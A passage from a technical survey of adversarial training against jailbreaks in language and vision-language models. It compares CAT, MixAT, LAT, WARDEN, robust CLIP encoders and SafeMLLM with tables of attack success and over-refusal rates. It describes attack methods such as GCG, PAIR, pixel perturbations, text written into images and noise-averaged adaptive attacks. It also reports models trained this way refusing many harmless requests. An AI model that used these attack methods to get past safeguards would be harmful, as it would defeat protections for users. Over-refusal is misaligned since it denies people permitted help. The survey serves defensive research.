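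These figures use their strictest measure, the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeds. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try several methods and needs only one to work. Dékány and colleagues try plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak: GCG, PAIR, PAP, human-written prompts, and two more automated searches, TAP and AutoDAN. The rate can't fall as testers add attacks, so it can be compared fairly only between models that faced the same set.

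Each cell in the following table gives the results for the undefended model, CAT and MixAT, in that order. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal, and the table shows the percentage that each model answers. MT-Bench scores open-ended answers, here out of 100. The last column gives the estimated training cost for CAT and MixAT only.

| Model | At least one attack succeeds (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) | MT-Bench | Cost |
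|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 / 67.5 / 15 | 98.8 / 50.0 / 74.0 | 61.4 / 53.7 / 54.3 | $20 / $11 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 / 95 / 52.5 | 99.2 / 68.8 / 55.2 | 60.0 / 54.9 / 52.1 | not given |
| Llama3-8B | 90 / 82.5 / 25 | 98.0 / 48.4 / 40.0 | 73.3 / 65.7 / 55.6 | $32 / $22 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100 / 82.5 / 12.5 | 94.4 / 73.2 / 59.2 | 75.3 / 68.1 / 62.4 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 / 92.5 / 15 | 99.2 / 52.4 / 40.4 | 85.3 / 71.8 / 62.3 | $57 / $30 |
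| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 / 82.5 / 7.5 | 98.8 / 42.0 / 47.2 | 85.4 / 72.4 / 70.3 | $113 / $53 |

MixAT is clearly more robust than CAT on every model. According to the abstract, attack success rates are below 20%, which is true of four models but not of Llama3-8B or Mistral-7B. The lower compute use comes from shorter training, 300 updates instead of 760.

MixAT causes a great deal of over-refusal. Llama3-8B refuses 2% of the XSTest requests before MixAT and 60% after it. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely reflect this, falling by at most 2.1 points on any of the six models. The Harmless test does not reveal most of it either, since Llama3-8B still answers 85% of those questions after MixAT.

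However, robustness and over-refusal are less tightly linked than the table suggests. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed. For each of the three models, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests, but the models answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Dékány and colleagues don't know why these rates differ so much. Until the cause is known, a developer could train several copies and keep the one that refuses the fewest harmless requests.

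A developer can also weaken the defence after training. MixAT makes all its changes through a LoRA correction BA to the original weights W, so the developer can scale the correction by using W + λBA, where λ is zero (no defence) or any positive number. On Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much.

### Defences that work on internal activity

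Each layer of a language model computes a new vector for every token. Latent adversarial training (LAT), which two groups proposed in 2024, perturbs these hidden vectors instead of the embeddings. The idea is that vectors deeper in the network may reflect a request's meaning more than its wording, so that one perturbation can stand in for many different jailbreaks.

Dékány and colleagues claim that MixAT beats the alternatives on both robustness and usefulness, but their own results for LAT don't fully support this. Against a published LAT version of Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT. But the LAT model answered 63.6% of XSTest and scored 67.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 40.0% and 55.6 for MixAT. Which model is better depends on how much a developer minds refusals. The comparison favours MixAT more on Zephyr-7B, where the researchers had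 to train LAT themselves and found it hard to tune. Attacks still succeeded on 97.5% of requests against one version. Another version lowered this to 52.5%, but its score on an easy science test fell from 81.0% to 31.7%.

Circuit breakers also act on the hidden vectors, but they don't need an attack during training. The developer trains the model so that its internal representations of harmful answers move away from their original values, while those of harmless text stay the same. If someone then gets past the refusal, the model should produce nonsense instead of a usable answer. In principle this covers jailbreaks that nobody has thought of yet, since it doesn't depend on the wording of the request. Dékány and colleagues don't compare MixAT with circuit breakers, so their results can't show which is better.

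### Why perturbed embeddings help, and what they may cost

CAT worked before anyone could explain why. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation using a linear transformer similar to Kumano's. Each prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, which the model has to infer and apply to a new input. Fu and Wang add a matrix W that turns inputs into embeddings. Training perturbs the embedded examples by up to ε, and the test attack changes the last M original examples by up to ρ, much as a jailbreak adds hostile text to the end of a request. They prove that the error under attack is at most of order

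$$\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}+1$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε makes the bound smaller, so training on perturbed embeddings limits the damage from altered inputs. This is weaker than proving that the error itself falls, especially since W comes out of the same training and may change with ε.

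Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model also implies that adversarial training weakens in-context learning. In the simplest case, with one feature of variance 1, many examples and W equal to 1, the formula multiplies the correct answer by 1/(1 + ε²). The model therefore predicts 80% of the correct value when ε is 0.5, half when ε is 1, and a tenth when ε is 3. Training against a stronger attacker makes the model rely less on its examples. In the limit, it always predicts zero, so changing the examples can't mislead it, but it also can't learn from them. It is unknown whether CAT has a similar effect on real language models. Its perturbations are small and apply only to harmful requests, which may confine the effect to those requests.

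The bound also suggests that W should have no very large or very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the variation among the singular values of the real model's embedding matrix, and call the method ER-CAT. The table shows results for the undefended model, CAT and ER-CAT. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Davinci003, an older model, after correcting for length.

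| Model | Win rate on ordinary requests (%) | GCG success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 |

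CAT makes ordinary answers much worse. Mistral-7B's win rate falls from 91.0% to 15.8%, and every other model loses at least 14 points. Dékány and colleagues found a much smaller loss on MT-Bench when they trained a different version of Mistral-7B with CAT. The damage may depend heavily on the settings, or MT-Bench may be less sensitive to it.

ER-CAT helps some models. Vicuna-7B recovers most of its lost win rate, and GCG succeeds only slightly more often than against CAT. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, the win rate falls by another 16 points, and one of the six attacks succeeds twice as often as against CAT. It is also hard to attribute the improvements to the new penalty, because Fu and Wang weighted the safety terms at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight could by itself preserve more usefulness. When they varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1, they found little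 effect and no clear trend.

### Concentrating on the hardest cases

CAT and MixAT average the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests that still get through can disappear among many that the model already handles. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the plain average with one that favours high losses. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attacks unchanged and in effect gives request i, with loss Lᵢ, the weight

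$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/c}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/c}}$$

For example, suppose three requests have losses of 1, 1 and 4. The hardest one gets 40% of the weight if c is 10, which is close to an equal share, and 91% if c is 1. WARDEN either learns c along with the model or recalculates it at every update, within a limit on how uneven the weights may become.

The method helps most where the original defence was weak. On Mistral-7B, it cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, with almost no change in the usefulness scores. In other cases, some of the added robustness came with more refusals. On Zephyr-7B, the same variant reduced the average from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of Harmless questions the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. One version of Llama3-8B reached 0% but answered only 65% of them. The results were better on top of MixAT, where Llama3-8B's average fell from 3.1%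 to 1.3% and the model answered all the Harmless questions, up from 90%. But those 40 questions are the easy test of over-refusal, and Zhang and colleagues did not run XSTest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested only plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They left out PAP, TAP and PAIR, the attacks that most often got past CAT in Dékány and colleagues' tests. On Llama3-8B, Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 6.3% against CAT before any reweighting, while Dékány and colleagues found at least one successful attack for 82.5% of requests against their own CAT version of the same model. WARDEN's low averages therefore don't show how well it resists rewritten requests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples of known attacks may not help against very different ones.

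### Altered words and inserted text

Models that score text offer a cleaner way to study whether robustness carries over from one attack to another. Search engines use such models to rank passages, and developers use them to rate a chatbot's answers during training. An attack on a ranking model has worked if an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one, so testers don't have to judge whether an answer is harmful.

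Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attack text scoring models by altering words and inserting new text. Someone could, for instance, paste the query "how to fix bicycle brakes" into a page about cakes so that the page ranks first. They find that training against swapped words or perturbed embeddings protects poorly against such insertions, so developers have to train on insertions as well. Combining training methods often made models more robust than training against any single attack, even when the models were tested on that same attack.

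The finding raises doubts about whether CAT would help with prompt injection, such as the hidden instructions in the recruiter's CV. The evidence is indirect because it comes from scoring models, which return a number instead of writing an answer as a chatbot does. Tamber and colleagues also found that adversarial training can make scoring models better at their ordinary task. The losses in chatbots may therefore come partly from teaching them to refuse, which scoring models don't need to learn.

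### What the usefulness tests cover

MMLU and similar tests use multiple-choice questions to check whether the model still knows what it learned before adversarial training, and mostly it does. MT-Bench and the win rates cover open-ended requests, where the damage is much larger. XSTest and the Harmless questions come closest to measuring how a model handles unfamiliar harmless requests, but they include only requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or style. Neither covers strange requests that don't sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe in the form of a railway timetable.

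None of these tests requires the model to learn from examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Adversarial training may do little harm to learning through fine-tuning, because MixAT makes only 300 updates, whereas Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues saw plasticity decline only after hundreds of billions of tokens of training. It is more likely to harm in-context learning, because it teaches the model to ignore parts of its prompt and could teach it to ignore too much. Both predictions are guesses until someone compares an adversarially trained model with an otherwise identical model that had no adversarial training.

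### When the attacker knows the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences it tested. The robustness gains described above are therefore less certain than the losses in usefulness. Attacks such as GCG and PAIR adapt to the model they target, but their designers did not build them to exploit the weaknesses of CAT or MixAT. The reported success rates measure how well a defence resists existing attacks, and a determined attacker may succeed more often.

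R2D2 learned to refuse blunt commands, so an attacker who knows this can simply ask politely. Dékány and colleagues also found that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 on only 7.5% of HarmBench requests but on 87.5% of the harmful requests in XSTest. PAIR, TAP and PAP all failed completely against MixAT on both collections. This is good evidence that MixAT's robustness isn't limited to HarmBench's style of request, though an adaptive attacker would also change the attack method.

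Measured robustness also depends on how hard testers try to break the model. Tamber and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust than it is when testers give the attack too few steps. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers to each harmful prompt from their Llama3-8B model trained with MixAT. More randomness in the sampling hardly changed the average rate of harmful answers but made it more likely that at least one of the ten would be harmful.

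Dékány and colleagues accept that adversarial training remains vulnerable to people who invent new strategies, and recommend combining it with filters and continued testing. However, a new attack doesn't reduce over-refusal. If one raised the attack success rate against MixAT on Llama3-8B from 25% to 80%, the model would lose most of its protection but still refuse 60% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

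## Image encoders trained to resist perturbed pictures

Pixels are easier to attack than tokens, and a slightly altered picture can make a multimodal model describe something that isn't there. The usual defence is to train the vision encoder to resist such changes. Some researchers adjust an existing encoder slightly, so that it still works with the models built around it. Others train an encoder against attacks on billions of pictures and then retrain the multimodal model around it. The retrained models have been much more robust and have lost less performance on unaltered pictures, but training their encoders takes far more computation.

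### How a picture reaches the language model

Most of the experiments use LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model whose language part has about 7 billion parameters. Its vision encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. CLIP divides a 336-by-336-pixel picture into 576 squares and computes a vector for each. A small network called the projection layer converts these into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings. The language model then processes them together with the embeddings of the user's question.

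Developers train LLaVA in two stages. They first train only the projection layer, using pictures with captions. They then train the projection layer and the language model together on conversations about pictures, a step called instruction tuning. CLIP's weights normally stay frozen in both stages.

Every step from pixels to answer has a gradient, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate, for every pixel at once, which change would do the most damage. The attacker's budget limits the size of these changes. A colour picture stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, for red, green and blue. A budget of 4/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 4, or about 1.6% of the range, which people rarely notice.

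Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. A picture of this size contains 338,688 numbers. Suppose moving any one of them across its full range shifts some score inside the encoder by 0.001. An attacker who moves all of them by 4/255 of that range in the harmful direction shifts the score by 5.3, while changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.009.

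Researchers usually measure the damage by having the model caption pictures and answer questions about them. CIDEr scores a caption by comparing it with captions that several people wrote for the same picture. It counts shared words and short phrases and gives more weight to the distinctive ones, so "Ferris wheel" counts for more than "a picture of". The score can exceed 100. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP gets about 121 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. For questions, researchers report accuracy as a percentage.

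### Hardened encoders that fit existing models

TeCoA, a method from 2022, fine-tunes CLIP on perturbed pictures from ImageNet and uses the name of each picture's class as the correct answer. FARE, from 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder φ₀ and trains the new encoder φ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\lVert \phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2\Big]$$

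where x is a picture and δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than ε. FARE is therefore adversarial training with CLIP's vector for the clean picture as the correct answer. Sim-CLIP is a related method that also keeps the new vectors close to CLIP's.

If the new encoder gives an attacked picture nearly the same vector that CLIP gave the clean one, a developer can replace CLIP with the new encoder in any model that uses it, without retraining anything else.

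However, compatibility may limit robustness. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, point out that FARE trains for only two passes through ImageNet, to avoid damaging what CLIP has learned. Training the new encoder to reproduce CLIP's vectors may also limit robustness, because CLIP is easy to attack, which suggests that its vectors depend partly on fragile features. In Kumano's model, the robust rule weighted the features differently from the clean rule, and an encoder that has to imitate the clean rule has less freedom to make that change.

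### Encoders trained against attacks from the start

In Robust-LLaVA, Malik and colleagues gave up compatibility with existing vision-language models. They took two large encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, that other researchers had adversarially trained on web-scale collections of captioned pictures and then on ImageNet. They ran LLaVA's training with these encoders so that the projection layer and the language model could learn to use the new vectors.

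In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained their own encoder, ΔCLIP. The attacker perturbs a picture so that it seems to match the wrong caption, and the encoder learns to match the perturbed picture with the right one. Training used about 5.8 billion pictures, counting repeats, which is more than two thousand times the roughly 2.6 million that FARE used in its two passes through ImageNet. It took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

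The table shows their results for LLaVA with each encoder. VQAv2 is a set of questions about everyday pictures. For the last row, Wang and colleagues also perturbed the pictures during instruction tuning, with a budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | VQAv2 accuracy, clean (%) | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
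| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 61.8 | 31.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP with adversarial tuning | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

The comparison favors ΔCLIP, which is a larger encoder and takes larger pictures than the others in the table. This probably explains why it beats ordinary CLIP on clean VQAv2 questions. In a separate comparison with a version of CLIP that takes pictures of the same size, ΔCLIP was slightly less accurate, at 75.9% against 76.6%, which is a small loss for the robustness it gains.

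Malik, Naseer and Khan made a fairer comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). They retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP to take 336-pixel pictures, and their main robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L comes from the same family as AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, but without the final training on ImageNet. The next table averages caption scores over two collections and question accuracy over four, with 500 pictures from each. The 8/255 columns use a stronger attack, which tries several reference answers and then attacks the pictures that withstood it again with more precise arithmetic.

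| Encoder | Captions, clean | 4/255 | 8/255, stronger attack | Questions, clean (%) | 4/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 35.2 | 22.4 |
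| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 25.9 |

Under the stronger attack, AdvXLCLIP-L beats FARE by 28.5 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points of question accuracy, the gains Malik and colleagues report in their abstract. On clean pictures, AdvXLCLIP-L loses 4.2 CIDEr points, while FARE loses 12.8. The compatible encoders therefore perform worse on both attacked and clean pictures, and their only advantage is that they avoid retraining.

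It is less certain that compatibility itself causes the difference. Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to the requirement to stay close to CLIP, but AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training. Training an encoder with FARE's objective on billions of pictures would separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did so. Retraining the language model does not seem to be the main cause. When Malik and colleagues fine-tuned the whole language model around each encoder in another set of runs, FARE's score on clean COCO pictures rose to 117.3, from 108.7 in the main comparison, but the stronger attack at 8/255 still reduced it to 18.0. AdvXL-G scored 47.1 under the same attack.

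### DAFT and better fine-tuning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, try to improve compatible encoders instead of replacing them. Their method, DAFT, keeps FARE's loss and adds a term that uses captions:

$$\max\big(0,\;\cos(\phi(x_a),t_{\text{wrong}})-\cos(\phi(x_a),t_{\text{right}})+0.2\big)+0.5\,\lVert\phi(x_a)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

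Here x_a is the perturbed picture, and the two t's are CLIP's vectors for the right caption and for the most similar wrong caption in the training batch. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If the picture's similarity is 0.30 with the right caption and 0.25 with the wrong one, the first term is 0.15. It is zero only when the similarity with the right caption is at least 0.2 higher. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar wrong caption instead, the trained encoder was hardly more robust than ordinary CLIP.

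For a fair comparison, DAFT and FARE were both trained on COCO. Under attack at 4/255, DAFT averaged 32.7 CIDEr on captions and FARE 30.6, while on clean pictures DAFT scored 80.8 and FARE 82.7. Question accuracy shows the same pattern with smaller differences. DAFT gains about two CIDEr points under attack and loses about two on clean pictures, so it mostly shifts the trade-off between robustness and clean performance rather than removing it.

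COCO is smaller than ImageNet, so both methods might do better with more data. FARE averaged 41.4 in Double Visual Defense, where it had trained on ImageNet and faced a similar attack with the same budget. But ΔCLIP averaged 81.2 in that test, and a caption term that adds two points will not make up the difference. DAFT's main advantage is that it needs little compute. It trains on two graphics processors, and developers can swap its encoder into an existing model.

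### Predicting which encoders will transfer

A developer who abandons compatibility has to choose a new encoder, and retraining LLaVA around each candidate takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues propose running a test first that takes much less. They freeze both CLIP and a robust encoder φᵣ, then learn a single matrix W that makes Wφᵣ(x) point in the same direction as CLIP's vector for the picture x. If a matrix is enough to translate between the two encoders, the robust one probably represents much of the same meaning as CLIP.

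They then use the translated vectors to classify pictures from other collections, choosing the class whose written description has the closest CLIP vector. An attacker perturbs the pictures with a budget of 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G kept much of their accuracy, while encoders trained only on ImageNet did noticeably worse. In Robust-LLaVA, which used an earlier version of the test, the smaller encoders stayed below 60% on every collection.

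The test predicted the later results correctly. Under the stronger attack, LLaVA averaged 7.3 on captions with ViT-B/16, an encoder trained only on ImageNet, compared with 32.9 with AdvXL-H and 34.4 with AdvXL-G. However, only these three encoders went through both the reported test and LLaVA training, so the results show that the test separated good candidates from a bad one, but not whether it could rank several good ones.

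Malik and colleagues conclude that encoders transfer well because they are trained on captioned pictures, and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison with ViT-B/16 doesn't establish this, because ViT-B/16 is much smaller and was trained on far less data. The AdvXL family provides better evidence. AdvXLCLIP-L, trained only on captioned pictures, beat the larger AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, which had extra training on ImageNet's class labels. This suggests that training on the labels did some harm, but a convincing test would need an equally large encoder trained without captions.

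### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to an ordinary LLaVA, without a special encoder, using three-step attacks at 4/255 during instruction tuning. The model became less robust and also performed worse on clean pictures. On clean pictures, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy fell from 54.6% to 36.6%. Under attack at 4/255, the caption score fell from 9.6 to 3.3 and question accuracy from 14.0% to 8.4%.

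CLIP stayed frozen during this training, which may explain the failure. A perturbed picture produces vectors with little usable information about what it shows, yet the language model is still trained to give the right answer, so it may learn to rely less on pictures in general. Freezing is probably not the whole explanation, though. In Double Visual Defense, Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning with ordinary CLIP, letting the encoder change slowly, and got what they call a completely crashed model.

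The same training, starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, helped against strong attacks but made almost no difference against the ordinary attack at 4/255. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, caption scores rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean pictures, caption scores fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and question accuracy fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. For captions, losing four points on clean pictures to gain two under the strongest attack is worthwhile only if such attacks are common. The tradeoff is better for questions, where accuracy rose 4.3 points under that attack and fell 2.5 points on clean pictures.

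The trade-off can be much worse on a particular dataset. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, adversarial tuning at 8/255 lowered ΔCLIP's clean score from 80.0 to 66.0 and raised its score under attack at 8/255 only from 44.6 to 45.0.

Malik and colleagues also tried updating the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning. Clean performance improved slightly, but the caption score under the stronger attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Further training, even adversarial training, can evidently erode an encoder's robustness. But Wang and colleagues gained robustness while updating ΔCLIP, perhaps because they set its learning rate to a twentieth of the rest of the model's. A developer who fine-tunes a robust encoder, say for X-rays, should therefore retest its robustness.

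### Losses that the averages hide

Robust encoders do much worse than ordinary CLIP on some harmless pictures, although AdvXLCLIP-L nearly matches CLIP's average scores on clean ones. Malik and colleagues tested captions on COCO pictures with 15 kinds of natural damage, such as snow, blur and low contrast. Between the mildest fog and the thickest, the score fell by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE. Reducing the contrast lowered it by 31% with ordinary CLIP and about 95% with each of the robust encoders. AdvXLCLIP-L did better than CLIP on a few kinds of damage, including random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Adversarial training may make an encoder depend on bold outlines and strong contrasts, which fog can remove but small perturbations can't.

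ΔCLIP is similarly uneven when it classifies pictures from collections it was not trained on. It recognised 91.7% of clean pictures of car models and 88.0% of attacked ones, compared with 63.8% and 12.7% for FARE. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures, it classified only 37.8% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 61.4% for ordinary CLIP.

Models with robust encoders are also worse at reading text in pictures. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, accuracy on clean pictures is 42.9% with ordinary CLIP, 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L, 31.0% with FARE and 22.6% with AdvXL-G. Training that discourages an encoder from reacting to small changes may make it harder to preserve small details such as letters.

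Giving the language model both an ordinary encoder and a robust one improves its performance on clean pictures but loses most of the robustness. Malik and colleagues tested this by pairing CLIP with AdvXL-G. The COCO score on clean pictures rose from 110.4 with AdvXL-G alone to 125.9, close to ordinary CLIP's 126.5. But an attack at 4/255 reduced the score to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for AdvXL-G alone. The attacker can change the pixels to mislead CLIP, and the language model cannot reliably identify which encoder's output is correct.

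These studies show that a language model can learn to use a robust encoder's vectors, since LLaVA's training succeeds with them. They don't test whether the finished model is as good at learning a new task from example pictures in the prompt or from further fine-tuning. They also don't measure over-refusal, though that matters less for the encoders themselves because none of the training teaches the model to refuse.

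### Chosen sentences and visual jailbreaks

The attacks described so far only make the model wrong, but an attacker can also perturb a picture to make the model produce a particular sentence, such as a false warning to reset a password. In Double Visual Defense, Wang and colleagues tried six such sentences on ten pictures each. The attack always worked against ordinary CLIP, even with perturbations of 4/255. At 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time against FARE, 27% against TeCoA, and 3% (two of 60 attempts) against the most heavily trained ΔCLIP model.

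A low attack success rate can also mean that the model makes little use of the picture. At 4/255, the attacks never made the models with TeCoA or ΔCLIP produce the attacker's chosen sentence. But under those attacks, captions from the TeCoA model scored only 65.2, while those from the ΔCLIP model scored 121.1, so only the ΔCLIP model still described the picture properly. Wang and colleagues therefore report both the success rate and the caption score.

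Malik and colleagues tested whether robust encoders also help against jailbreaks, although they did not train on harmful requests. They paired a perturbed picture with about 1,200 text prompts that tend to draw toxic language from a model, and counted the toxic answers with an automatic classifier.

| Encoder | Toxic answers at 16/255 | At 64/255 | At 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
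| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At a budget of 16/255, each of the robust encoders cuts the number of toxic answers by at least half, and they differ modestly. AdvXLCLIP-L's advantage is clearest at larger budgets, where the attacker can change each pixel value by a quarter or half of its range and the damage is easy to see. At the largest budget, FARE did worse than ordinary CLIP.

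The results are encouraging but narrow. The table has no row for unaltered pictures, so it is unclear how many of the remaining toxic answers the text prompts would have produced without the perturbation. A classifier of toxic language also detects insults and obscenity better than it detects useful help with a crime. And pixel budgets don't cover jailbreaks written as text inside an image, which a useful encoder has to read correctly. When Wang and colleagues attacked their robust models at 16/255, traces of the chosen sentence seemed to appear in the perturbed pictures, so an attacker who can't mislead the encoder with faint patterns may end up writing the message in the picture.

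### Random changes at inference

Adding random noise to each picture before the encoder processes it can protect an existing model without any training. Malik and colleagues found that this raised the scores of an ordinary LLaVA under attack from almost zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean pictures.

The earlier calculation shows that noise does little harm to a clean picture because random changes mostly cancel, but it doesn't explain why noise counteracts an attack. If the encoder only added up pixel values, the attacker's shift of 5.3 would remain despite the noise. But real encoders are not linear. The attacker has tuned the pixels to one exact combination that produces an unusual vector, and noise disturbs that combination. As Malik and colleagues increased the noise, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53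 to 0.71. With their adversarially tuned model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise had little room to improve it.

The defence works best when the attacker doesn't know about it. Someone who does know can look for a perturbation that works on average over many noisy copies of the picture:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(x+\delta+n_k)$$

where L is the model's loss on the correct answer and n₁ to n_K are random samples of noise. The attacker no longer depends on one exact combination of pixels. Malik and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, with noise covering the range that the defence used, and the defence still improved the scores substantially. Knowing that the model adds noise is therefore not always enough to defeat it. But they acknowledge that the protection does not extend to attackers with full knowledge who adapt completely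 to the defence, and they recommend it only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

Secrecy also helps in other ways. Pictures that Malik and colleagues built to fool ordinary CLIP barely affected a model with AdvXL-G, whose COCO score stayed at about 110. But a developer who releases a model's weights, or uses a public encoder, has to assume that attackers can develop their pictures on the same model or encoder. Noise is then a weak substitute for a robust encoder, because the developer can't hide it for long and attackers can test pictures against it as often as they like.

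## Training whole multimodal models against jailbreaks

A robust vision encoder makes faint changes to a picture less effective as attacks, but it doesn't stop a harmful question written on the picture. Developers have to train the rest of the multimodal model to refuse such requests. Two methods from 2025, SafeMLLM and E²AT, do this with adversarial training. In their developers' tests, jailbreaks that had often worked almost always failed after the training. The evidence that the models stayed useful is weaker, because neither group tested them on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

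### Pictures as part of a jailbreak

Attackers use pictures in at least three ways. One is to alter the pixels, as in the previous section, so that the picture makes the model more likely to comply with a typed request. This usually requires access to the model's weights.

They can also put the request in the picture as readable text and type something harmless. For example, a customer who wants the bookshop's assistant to name the murderer might send a photograph of a handwritten note with the question on it. This requires no access to the model's weights or gradients. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) examined why FigStep, an attack of this kind, succeeds. It found that the encoder and projection layer pass on much of the picture's meaning even without a separate step for reading text.

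Finally, attackers can split a request between the picture and the text so that neither part looks harmful alone. The customer might send a drawing of the vicar and type "Did he do it?" A filter that checks the text and the picture separately would allow both.

These categories overlap, and *Seeing the Threat* adds that studies often report high success rates without defining success consistently. This makes the rates hard to compare across studies, even for the same attack.

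### SafeMLLM

Adversarial training on real pictures is slow because LLaVA turns each picture into 576 vectors, and the model has to process them all at every step of the inner search. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* by leaving the picture out. Their method, SafeMLLM, places eight artificial token embeddings before a harmful request, where the picture would normally go, and eight more after it, where an attacker might add text. The inner search adjusts these embeddings for 40 steps, and they don't have to match any real picture or word.

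The search tries to make the model begin with an agreeing phrase c, such as "Sure, here are the steps", instead of a refusal r. It minimises

$$-\log p(c)\;-\;\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(c)-\log p(r)\big)$$

where the probabilities depend on the request and the artificial embeddings, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and λ is 0.1. The outer step keeps the embeddings fixed and trains the model on the same loss with c and r exchanged, so that it learns to refuse.

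The second term compares the two answers, and it flattens out once the model clearly prefers the right one. In the outer step, when the log-probability of the refusal is 5 higher than that of the agreeing phrase, this term is only 0.007 before weighting. Training therefore gains little from making the agreeing phrase even less likely, which CAT needed cut-offs to prevent. But the term can also be almost zero when the model is very unlikely to produce either answer, for example if the log-probabilities are −50 for the refusal and −60 for the agreeing phrase. Yin and colleagues saw this in models trained with only the second term, which often produced fragments of words. Adding the first term fixed the problem by making the refusal itself likely.

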